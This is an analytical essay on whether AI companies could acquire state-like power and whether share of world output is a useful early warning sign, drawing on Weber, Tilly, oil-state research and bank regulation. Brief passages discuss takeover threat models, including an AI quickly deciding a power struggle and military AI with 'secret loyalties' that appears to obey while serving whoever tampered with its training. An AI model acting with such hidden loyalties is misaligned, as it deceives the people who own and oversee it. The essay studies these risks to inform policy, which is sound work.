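A $100 billion market with a 40% margin can support four developers that each spend $10 billion on new models. If development costs triple while the market doubles, it can support only two. Korinek and Vipra report that computing costs for leading models had been roughly tripling each year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at least that fast in 2024 and 2025, so rising costs didn't necessarily reduce the number of companies the market could support.

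AI models benefit much less from network effects than social networks, which keep users partly by becoming more useful as more people join. A leading AI provider could still keep its position because customers tend to stay with what they know, and a developer with better AI can use it to build the next model faster. If that advantage keeps growing, competitors' models could stop being good substitutes even while several companies remain in business.

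So far, leads have been short. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every competitor. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had joined the leaders within 17 months of its founding. In an earlier version of the paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), Korinek and Vipra expected the most capable models to come from a concentrated market, with intense competition just behind them. That description still seems reasonable, though the leading company has changed.

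Vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, could make it harder to switch AI providers. Google and Microsoft already build AI into their email and office software, so a customer that changes AI models might also have to change how its staff write documents. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards to make switching easier. They also suggest rules like those for electric utilities, to stop providers from unfairly favoring some customers.

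Customers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. The developer can't later withdraw a downloaded copy. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customize, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, which The Record covered. This alternative limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can demand from customers whose work doesn't require the best model.

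The committee chairs also warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. If so, companies can become dependent on a particular model even when no provider can cut them off. The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Under such a ban, a defense contractor that also had to avoid Claude would have fewer substitutes, which would give the remaining American providers more leverage.

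### Who can cut off the AI companies?

AI providers have powerful suppliers of their own, including the companies that rent them computing power. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI while developing competing models. OpenAI has since spread its computing across several suppliers, which reduces the danger.

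Colossus 1, the data center that Anthropic rents from its competitor SpaceXAI, has about a quarter as much computing power as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. Losing it would hurt Anthropic, especially if other data centers were full, but SpaceXAI would also lose a large customer. Amazon and Google have even less reason to cut Anthropic off, because they own part of the company and also sell it computing power.

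Chips are harder to replace than AI models. Nvidia has most of the market, but Google and Amazon design alternatives that Anthropic also uses. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC to make their chips, and a new factory takes years to build. TSMC's 2025 revenue was around $120 billion, about 0.1% of world output, yet its customers would have much more trouble replacing it than most businesses would have replacing Claude or ChatGPT.

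## At what point does economic size become power like a state's?

TSMC could disrupt much of the world's computing, but it can't tax anyone, and a Taiwanese court could send its managers to prison. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined a state as a community that successfully claims the only legitimate right to use physical force within a territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state permits. A bank's armed guards, for example, work under a license that the government can take away.

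Economic size plays no part in this definition. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* quotes sociologist Michael Mann's estimate that the English state in 1505 used less than 1% of the nation's wealth. The money paid for the king's household, a few advisers, courts, coins and an occasional war.

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) argues that states grew by fighting wars. Rulers needed money for wars, and to collect it they set up tax offices, courts and police, which also helped them suppress rivals at home. With fewer rivals, they could collect more tax and fight bigger wars. Tilly warns that the essay offers "no evidence worthy of the name", but the British figures fit his account. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and taxes seldom fell all the way back after a war.

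Rulers also had to disarm their own nobles. The Tudors broke up English lords' private armies and tore down their fortresses. Cardinal Richelieu began doing the same in France in the 1620s, and it took about another half-century to finish.

### Four tests

Weber's and Tilly's accounts suggest four tests of whether a company has state-like power.

| Test | What an ordinary company does | What a state-like company could do |
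|---|---|---|
| Tax | Charges customers, who can refuse to buy | Collects money from people who have bought nothing |
| Rules | Sets terms for people who sign a contract | Sets rules for people who never agreed to them |
| Force | Hires guards within limits the government sets | Uses force that the government hasn't allowed and can't stop |
| Defiance | Sues, lobbies or moves abroad | Ignores a final court order and suffers no consequences |

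A ruler can take the house of someone who doesn't pay, whereas a monopolist can only cut them off, even if both keep the same share of what they collect. Tilly borrows an example from the historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince spends 50 on soldiers, collects 75 in taxes and keeps 25. An AI monopolist with costs of $50 billion and sales of $75 billion would also keep a third of what it collected.

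No AI company passes any of these tests today. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but turning down a contract is legal, and Anthropic challenged the penalties in court. The East India Company passed the first three tests in Bengal but could never ignore Parliament.

A company could come close to passing the rules test with few people noticing. If nearly every employer in a country used the same AI model to screen job applicants, the model's developer would be making choices that affected applicants who had never agreed to its terms. The government could still outlaw the practice, so the developer would have this power only while the government allowed it.

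### When does money buy other kinds of power?

In *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann distinguishes four sources of power: ideological (shared beliefs and rituals), economic (production and trade), military (organized violence) and political (the regulation of a territory). He argues that no single source can determine how a whole society works. Domhoff, who builds on Mann's theory, adds that any of the four can turn into any other.

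Mann also distinguishes power that works by command from power that doesn't. A general gives orders, and soldiers knowingly obey them. A fall in the price of coffee can ruin a grower without anyone ordering it. Economic power mostly works in this second way, even when one large buyer causes the price to fall. It becomes state-like when the buyer can give orders that the grower has to follow.

How much money it takes to get military power depends on who else has an army. In Tudor England, the Percy family kept soldiers and castles on the Scottish border. They threatened the Crown but also protected it from Scottish invaders, so disarming them was delicate. Rockefeller was far richer, but he couldn't have kept a private army on the Canadian border, because the US government would have stopped him.

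Lending to a government didn't reliably give the lenders control of it either. The French Crown borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522, and by 1715 it owed about eighteen years' revenue. The lenders had some leverage, since the king would want to borrow again, but the Crown went bankrupt more than once in that period and left them unpaid.

AI could make it easier to turn economic power into ideological power. 80,000 Hours worries that people will come to depend on AI advisers that subtly favor the companies that built them, by design or because nobody thought carefully about their training. Economic power would be harder to use this way if people could compare advice from competing companies.

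### Why AI might make it cheaper

Using money to rule has always required many people's cooperation. Weber observed that rulers keep their staff loyal with pay and honor. Tilly noted that no European king could afford enough officials to reach every citizen, so kings governed through local lords, who might rebel. When ordinary people resisted strongly, rulers gave them rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. A ruler whose AI systems could collect taxes, police the streets and fight wars would have much less reason to make such concessions.

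Tilly describes something close to this in many newer states, which got their weapons and military training from a foreign patron such as the United States or the Soviet Union. Their rulers didn't have to bargain with their own people for an army, and the armed forces came to overshadow every other organization. A government that bought most of its military strength from an AI company might have as little need to bargain with its people.

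Like Amodei and 80,000 Hours, Drago and Laine worry in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments will stop needing their citizens' work and taxes. They compare AI to oil. A government that lives on oil money gains little from educating its people, because its income doesn't depend on their skills. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it won't run out and could eventually replace human workers entirely. They add that a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to support its citizens might fall behind countries that didn't.

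In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate tax share toward these oil shares as a sign that the curse had begun.

Corporate tax revenue is an imperfect sign of how much a government needs its people, because most companies that pay the tax still depend on workers and customers at home. A government could double this revenue by raising the rate on supermarkets and carmakers and still need its people as much as before. The share of revenue that comes from companies with very few workers would be a better sign.

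Another objection is that governments also need votes. Retired people do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians compete hard for their support. 80,000 Hours replies that AI might change society so quickly that elections every few years would have little influence, and that lobbying and misinformation could distort the results. It also argues that people couldn't threaten to strike or rebel if AI ran the economy and the army. Votes would then be the last protection, and they would work only if officials and soldiers, or the AI systems that replaced them, kept respecting the results.

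How much AI concentrates power could also depend on how scarce it is. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient weapons. Bronze was so rare that only a small elite of chariot warriors had it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth then became more equal. Advanced AI chips are scarce, like bronze, but free downloadable models could be more like iron if people had enough computing power to run them.

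### Do oil states support the comparison?

Oil states differ in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers like Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would have the same effect if rulers had advanced AI, since surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolts hopeless.

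Researchers dispute Haber and Menaldo's finding that oil doesn't generally weaken democracy. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, which go back to 1800, and found that oil's effect depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it.

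Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, seven Western companies took most of the profits from oil outside the West. Nearly all oil-exporting governments in the developing world then seized foreign companies' assets, mostly in the 1970s, and began collecting the money themselves. Lall reanalyzed the data with a different method for filling in missing values and also found that oil hindered democracy only after the nationalizations.

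Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that even oil's recent effect on democracy comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers and Indonesia became democratic. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which pools the results of many studies, finds a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, but the link varies considerably between regions and institutions. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's recent discovery of a great deal of oil hasn't fundamentally transformed its politics.

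The strongest evidence is that oil helps existing dictatorships survive, which Ross (2015) considers well established. There is much weaker evidence that it undermines established democracies, the main concern of Amodei's argument. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) studied 12 countries. Drago and Laine report that most became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic didn't. Norway had been a stable democracy with capable, honest officials for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

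Oil did little harm to democracy while foreign companies kept most of the profits, and more harm once governments received them. The comparison with oil therefore suggests that governments with AI revenue could become less accountable to their citizens, but it is weak evidence that AI companies would come to rule.

The comparison with oil states is also too reassuring in one respect. An oil state that runs short of money can start taxing its people's work, and several oil exporters are now trying to build other industries. If AI had made most people's work worthless, a government could not fall back on taxing it.

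### Can states still overpower giant companies?

Governments have taxed, nationalized and broken up very large companies, and jailed their leaders. The United States split Standard Oil into 34 companies, and South Korea imprisoned the head of Samsung. In the oil nationalizations of the 1970s, which were on a larger scale, many fairly poor countries took control of their oil from companies that had dominated the industry worldwide.

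Iran had tried to nationalize its oil industry in 1951 and failed. By the 1970s, demand was growing faster than new discoveries, so buyers could no longer replace one country's oil as easily. The exporting countries were also coordinating through the OPEC cartel. A small country that tried to nationalize an AI company's local business today would be closer to Iran's position in 1951, because the company could serve its other customers from data centers elsewhere.

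The company's home government is in a much stronger position. It can send police into the company's data centers and ask a court to freeze its bank accounts. The company also needs courts to enforce its contracts, patents and property rights, and Domhoff argues that only a state can provide these services for long. Even a company that produced a tenth of its country's output would depend on the government for this enforcement, unless it could protect its property itself.

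Other powerful people would also have reasons to resist. 80,000 Hours points out that most politicians, judges and business leaders would lose from an extreme concentration of power, though they would have to notice it in time. In a related argument, Amodei tells billionaires they should support a well-designed tax, perhaps one aimed at AI companies, because otherwise they'll get a bad one "designed by a mob".

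Nationalization, however, might not make AI less dangerous. If a government seized an AI company that supplied much of the economy, it would get the company's revenue and its AI workforce. That would end the company's independent power, but it could free the government from depending on its citizens, as oil money did for some governments after the 1970s. Breaking the company into competitors would avoid putting the whole AI workforce under one management, but the government might still get most of its revenue from taxing AI.

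All these measures are more likely to work if governments act early. Richelieu could use royal troops against the nobles' castles because enough soldiers still obeyed the king. A government whose police, tax office and army all ran on one company's AI might be unable to act against that company.

### Which share would give the earliest warning?

Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion a year, collects $300 billion in taxes, and spends $20 billion on military equipment, software and services. An AI company based there makes a profit equal to half its value added and pays a quarter of that profit in tax. The table shows how large the company would have to be to account for 25% of each total, if the totals stayed the same.

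| Total | 25% of the total | Company's size | Company's size as % of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's military purchases | $5bn | $5bn of sales | 0.004% |
| Country's output | $250bn | $250bn of value added | 0.2% |
| Country's tax revenue | $75bn | $600bn of value added | 0.5% |
| World output | $32,000bn | $32,000bn of value added | 25% |

The company would pass the military line at a fiftieth of the size needed to pass the national output line. At a quarter of world output, it would be 32 times as large as the country's present economy.

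The tax line comes later than the output line because this company pays only 12.5% of its value added in tax, while the country pays 30%. If the government taxed the company's profits at 75%, as it might tax oil, the company would reach the tax line at $200 billion of value added, before the output line. A tax-based warning can therefore come too late if a company pays little tax. OpenAI and Anthropic both had operating losses last quarter, so they probably owe little tax on profits, however much influence they have.

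Past cases also support looking at force and taxes before output. Before it conquered Bengal, the East India Company's sales equaled at most 0.1% of world output, or about 3% of what Bengal and its neighboring provinces produced. Neither figure would have caused alarm, but the Company already had troops in Bengal that the nawab didn't command. In the Congo, tax revenue would have given the clearest warning, since nearly half of it came from Katanga before the province seceded. None of these shares would have predicted the coup in Guatemala, where United Fruit supplied only 2.5% of government revenue and the U.S. government supplied the force.

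Armed force outside the government's control is probably the earliest sign of power like a state's, but a supplier with a large share of military purchases doesn't always control the armed forces. Many countries buy all their fighter jets from one manufacturer, and their air forces still decide where the jets fly. Weber similarly distinguished staff who own the tools of government from staff who don't. A medieval lord who brought his own knights to the king's war could take them home again, but a modern officer can't take the army's tanks with him when he leaves.

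For AI, the most useful figure would be the share of military work that depends on systems a supplier could stop or redirect without the military's consent. Anthropic could not stop or redirect the Pentagon's copy of Claude. Spending is a poor substitute, since a cheap model might do essential work. A military could get a better estimate by running an exercise with one supplier's systems switched off.

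Such an exercise wouldn't detect what 80,000 Hours calls secret loyalties. A military AI system could appear to follow orders while secretly serving the company or official who had tampered with its training. The military would own the system and not need the supplier, but someone else would control it.

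## When would this measure miss a danger or raise a false alarm?

A warning threshold based on output share can miss a dangerous actor that produces little or flag a harmless one that produces a lot. Suppose regulators investigated every actor whose value added exceeded 1% of world output, or $1.28 trillion a year. The table shows how this rule would apply to six invented actors.

| Invented actor | Value added per year | Share of world output | Flagged? | Dangerous? |
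|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose AI can shut down power grids | $1bn | 0.0008% | No | Yes |
| Company that keeps its best models for itself | $40bn | 0.03% | No | Possibly |
| One of three providers of very cheap AI | $64bn | 0.05% | No | If the three stopped competing |
| 2,000 independent AI companies, counted together | $2.56tn | 2% | Yes | No |
| Regulated AI utility | $1.5tn | 1.2% | Yes | Only if the regulator loses control |
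| Democracy that shares its growth widely | $51tn | 40% | Yes | Not to its own citizens |

Changing the threshold doesn't help much. If it were low enough to flag the hacking company, it would also flag thousands of ordinary businesses. No company on Earth would be flagged at a threshold high enough to exclude the democracy. Even a 1% threshold would flag more than a dozen existing countries.

### Dangerous actors with small sales

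Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* gives two reasons why AI could decide a political or military struggle before it has much effect on the economy. First, AI has to be cheaper than people to replace workers everywhere, but a faction that wanted to control a government might need only one very capable system. If that system cost $1 million a day, as in his example, a year's use would cost 0.0003% of world output. Second, companies need years to design products, test them and build factories, while power can change hands faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

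Kokotajlo criticizes using world economic growth to time the arrival of powerful AI, but his argument also applies to output shares, which rise only after somebody puts the AI to productive use. He points out that European powers already ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, about 150 years before world growth took off. That is a fair example of power arriving before growth, although Europeans conquered most of India and Africa later. He accepts that with AI, growth could come before power.

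Control of AI can change hands with no change in output. Stead and Hobbs list hacking and seizure by force among the ways an actor could gain control of AI instantly. If a general seized a company's data centers and kept serving its customers, the company's sales that week would look normal.

The measure could miss the danger from a company that keeps its best models for itself. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 20 million digital workers, rents half of them to customers, and uses the rest for its own weapons research. If it moves the rented half to that research too, its sales fall to zero while its AI workforce stays the same size. Its output share could fall just as it became more dangerous, because national accounts usually value work that a company does for itself at cost. Kokotajlo imagines superpowers hoarding AI in the same way during a cold war, so that world growth stays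 ordinary.

For the cheap provider, we can use the earlier formula for a company's revenue. Suppose AI does 30% of the world's human work at 2% of human wages, and three equal companies supply it. Each company's revenue is:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.02 × ⅓ = 0.1% of world output

Suppose three AI companies each do a tenth of all the work that people used to do, and each earns 0.1% of world output. While they compete, customers can leave any one of them, so the low share is a reasonable guide to each company's power. Then two of them merge, and the merged company and its remaining rival both raise their prices to 20% of human wages. If customers keep buying as much as before, the merged company's revenue rises to 2% of world output, 20 times what either company earned before. Regulators relying on this measure would see the jump only after customers had lost their cheaper alternatives.

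### Statistics that arrive too late

The first official estimate of US GDP comes out about 30 days after each quarter ends, and BEA (2026) describes it as the timeliest in the world. World totals take much longer. The World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) added GDP for 2025 on July 1, 2026, 18 months after that year began.

Suppose an actor's output doubles every three months from January 1, while everyone else's stays the same. If its share starts at *s*, its share after *t* months is:

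*s* × 2^(*t*/3) / (1 − *s* + *s* × 2^(*t*/3))

The published share would be lower than this, because each figure averages output over a whole quarter or year. The April columns assume that every country publishes its statistics as fast as BEA does.

| Share on January 1 | Actual share on April 30 | Quarterly figure published that day | Actual share 18 months after the start | Annual figure published that day |
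|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.14% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 39% | 5% |
| 5% | 12% | 7% | 77% | 22% |

An actor that started with 1% of world output would already control 39% on the day the annual figures showed its share as 5%. Its share would pass 50% less than two months later.

No company has grown this fast at that size. Anthropic's revenue was doubling slightly faster than this in the second quarter of 2026, but it was less than 0.1% of world output. The delay does little harm at ordinary growth rates. If the actor grew 10% a year, its share would rise only from 1% to 1.15% in 18 months.

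Delays can also get longer. A government shutdown pushed the first estimate of GDP for the third quarter of 2025 from October 30 to December, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025). By then, an actor that doubled in size every three months would have more than tripled since the quarter began. Errors in the estimates matter much less than delays. From 2000 to 2024, BEA's first and third estimates of annualized growth differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, or about 0.13% of a quarter's GDP.

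Watching the leading countries separately would give somewhat earlier warning than watching the world total. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed that growth would probably speed up in a few countries first, but he still thought most of his objections applied.

### Large shares that aren't dangerous

The 2,000 independent companies together have 2% of world output, but each has only 0.001% on average, and nobody can direct them all. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index can show how divided the output is. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. For example, a market with an index of 3,000 is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal-sized companies.

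*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gets about 28 for organizations that supply AI models, but it counts business relationships instead of money. According to the paper, market shares based on revenue would probably show more concentration. Menlo Ventures' estimates of what businesses spent on access to language models in 2025 imply fewer than four. The calculation should also count separate managements rather than shareholders, since a company with a million small shareholders still has one chief executive.

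A company's share can also rise because it gives customers more choice. Suppose ten equal-sized towns each have one shop, all with different owners. A national chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the sales. The concentration index in each town falls from 10,000 to 5,000, but the national index rises from 1,000 to 2,750. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, cites research that found national concentration rose while local concentration fell between 1990 and 2014. It also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone isn't a reliable measure of market power. An AI company that entered 50 countries could raise its share of world output while giving customers in each country another supplier.

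The regulated utility has 1.2% of world output, but a regulator decides what it charges and whom it must serve. If the regulator also limits its profit to 6% a year on $3 trillion of capital, the owners get $180 billion, or 0.14% of world output. Most of the rest pays workers and lenders and replaces equipment. The utility would become dangerous if its managers could secretly use its AI for themselves, or if the regulator came to depend on that AI.

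If a democracy produces 40% of world output, its citizens may have little to fear, because nobody controls all of that output and voters can replace the government. Foreigners have more reason to worry, because they can't vote there. If the country had 5% of the world's people and used its wealth to dictate terms to the rest, it could disempower most of humanity while treating its own citizens well.

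### How companies could stay below the line

Once regulators attach penalties to a number, companies have a reason to change the number without changing anything else. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. Suppose a company has value added of $1.4 trillion, just above the 1% line. It could try several ways of getting below it:

- **Splitting.** The founder divides the company into two firms with $700 billion each and keeps voting control of both. Regulators could respond by adding together all firms under common control, but exclusive contracts can also tie firms together when they have different owners.
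- **Moving profits.** The company transfers its model to a trust run by the founder's friends and pays it $300 billion a year in license fees. The company's profit and value added both fall by $300 billion. A subsidiary's profits would still count.
- **Pricing below cost.** The company cuts its prices until it sells for $100 billion what costs it $150 billion in rented chips and electricity. Its value added is now minus $50 billion, even if half the world's hospitals depend on it. This is expensive, so it would mainly suit a company with a rich parent or a government behind it.

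A company could also fall below a line based on profit by spending more on research. If it had $1.4 trillion in profit and spent $200 billion of that on renting more computing, its profit would drop below the line while its AI became more capable.

Banks have already done something similar. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, scores the largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and banks with high scores must hold more capital. The committee found that banks shrank their positions around year-end, when supervisors collect the data. It attributed about half of these contractions to "window dressing", according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

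Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the committee preferred daily averages to year-end figures. If a bank holds $100 billion all year but only $80 billion on December 31, the year-end figure is 20% too low, while the daily average is almost exactly right. Output share already covers a whole year, so a company couldn't hide its share with a brief reduction at year-end. But it could lower a year-end count of its AI chips by leasing them out in late December.

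### The case for using it anyway

The strongest argument for output share is that it can be calculated the same way for very different actors and periods. We can compare, at least roughly, the Dutch East India Company in 1637 with Anthropic now, or a company with a government. Computing power can't be used for the first comparison, because there were no computers in 1637. Outsiders can also check much of the data, because listed companies publish audited accounts and statistical offices calculate GDP by international rules, so neither a company nor its critics can simply choose the answer. Money can buy chips, lawyers or soldiers, so a large share is a reason to look more closely even when nobody knows what form the danger would take.

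Political scientists have tested a similar measure, the capability ratio, which compares two countries' military and economic resources, including soldiers, population and steel production. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that it was barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes between countries ended. When they used machine learning to combine the same data differently, the new score did about ten times as well.

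This suggests that the data behind output shares could be more useful than the share itself. But Carroll and Kenkel could train their model on many past disputes, and there are no past AI takeovers to train one on. Anyone who combines signs of AI power will have to decide largely by judgment how much weight to give each one.

The bank rules show one way to combine size with other measures. Size makes up only 20% of a bank's score, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Cross-border business, connections to other institutions, complexity and how hard the bank would be to replace count for 20% each. A bank needs an average of 130 points to face extra requirements. One that scored 300 for size and 80 in every other category would average 124 and not face them. One that scored 100 for size, 400 for being hard to replace and an average of 133 on the rest would average about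 180. Under the thresholds BIS publishes, it would have to hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets.

Regulators could also keep the signs separate and vary the response. Suppose four of 100 large actors are dangerous, and output share flags half of the dangerous actors and 10% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that a separate sign, such as control over systems that an army needs, is equally accurate and its errors are independent of those made using output share.

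| Rule | Dangerous actors flagged (of 4) | Harmless actors flagged (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Output share alone | 2 | 10 |
| Either sign | 3 | 18 |
| Both signs | 1 | 1 |

Either sign could justify a modest response, such as an inspection, because missing a dangerous actor is worse than inspecting a harmless one. A government should want much more evidence before breaking up a company.

Some existing projects could supplement this measure. *New tool for researching AI power balance across countries* introduces AI Power Atlas, a map that compares countries on six things, including computing power, talent and industrial use of AI, without combining them into one ranking. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) scores AI providers on how much influence the people they affect have over them, and reports pilot results. Such scores could help distinguish the regulated utility from a company that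 is accountable to nobody.

Adding indicators doesn't solve the problem of delay. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) compared countries using data collected in October 2026, but its OECD index of AI was for 2024 and its IMF index was for 2023.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure power over AI. It argues that a single number for an actor's total power makes little sense, because power is a relationship between two actors. A company might have a lot of power over universities and very little over the army.

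Their index would therefore describe each pair of actors separately, using a framework from the political scientist Robert Dahl. The table shows this framework applied to an invented case in which an AI company threatens to leave a country if parliament passes a safety law.

| Dimension | What it means | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the company could use | A model that hospitals rely on |
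| Means | How it uses them | The threat to leave |
| Scope | Which of parliament's actions it can affect | The vote on the law |
| Degree | How much it changes the probability | From 70% to 40% |
| Cost to the company | What it costs to exert the influence | Lost sales if it leaves |
| Cost to parliament | What it costs to give in | A less safe country |

Output share would be evidence about only the first of these dimensions. The last needs a clearer definition, because Kim and colleagues define it in one place as the cost of complying and in another as the cost of refusing. Both costs matter because parliament will compare them when deciding how to vote.

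The index would cover at least four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It would publish a profile of each actor, scores for each pair and a written report. It wouldn't aim to make everyone equally powerful, because governments ought to have more power than companies to make rules.

Nobody has built the index yet. Kim and colleagues propose choosing its indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again until their views stop changing much. Anonymity should make it easier for someone from a small charity to disagree with a large company. The experts would also have to decide where the data will come from and who will publish the results.

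Some indicators could be easy to manipulate. Kim and colleagues mention press release counts as an imperfect sign of influence over the political agenda, and a company could quickly raise or lower that count. An index that treated the whole technology sector as one actor would also miss the hacking company, although Kim and colleagues suggest that the final version could divide the sector into individual firms.

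### What would companies have to report, and who could act?

Companies and governments hold most of the missing information. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) points out that the organizations that compile AI indexes often lack access to government data and can't make anyone produce more data. Some of these organizations may not last long. The paper argues that governments should monitor AI continuously themselves.

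The bank rules again offer a model. The Basel Committee explains that banks supply the data, national authorities validate it, and the score determines how much extra capital each bank must hold. AI companies could have similar reporting duties, with each report designed to address a particular weakness of output share as a measure.

| Problem | What a company would report | How regulators could check |
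|---|---|---|
| No published value added | Wages, depreciation, interest and pre-tax profit | Tax records |
| Models kept for internal use | Chips used for its own work, and test results for its best model | Cloud providers' records, outside testers |
| Cheap AI that many people rely on | Amount of use in hospitals, banks and government | Surveys of large customers |
| Fast growth | Sales and computing use every month | Payment and electricity records |
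| Splitting and moving profits | Who controls votes, licenses and exclusive contracts | Company registers, auditors |
| Military or cyber capability | Results of dangerous-capability tests | Security agencies |

These duties would have to start well below 1% of world output, and they couldn't depend on sales alone, or the hacking company would never have to report anything. Computing power or test results would be a better trigger for these duties, though a small company with neither large sales nor many chips could still avoid them.

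A statistical office can warn of dangerous concentration but can't do much about it. An army could hire a second supplier, a utility regulator could control prices, and a legislature could tax a company or break it up. American competition authorities couldn't act on size alone. Foreign governments could restrict the company's access to their markets, but they couldn't easily seize data centers in another country.

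Legislatures and courts might act too slowly. If an actor's output doubled every three months, it would grow 16-fold while a legislature spent a year on a new law. The federal case that broke up Standard Oil took five years. Banks, by contrast, know in advance what each regulatory score will require of them. An AI rule could work the same way, with inspections at one share of world output and limits on buying more chips at a higher share.

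The hardest case is when the dangerous actor is a government, since it would be in charge of collecting the data. Courts, opposition parties and other countries would need enough public information to recognize the danger without its help. But publishing everything would be unsafe, because details of a new cyber capability could help attackers. A security agency could review those details in secret, though it might want to use the capability itself.
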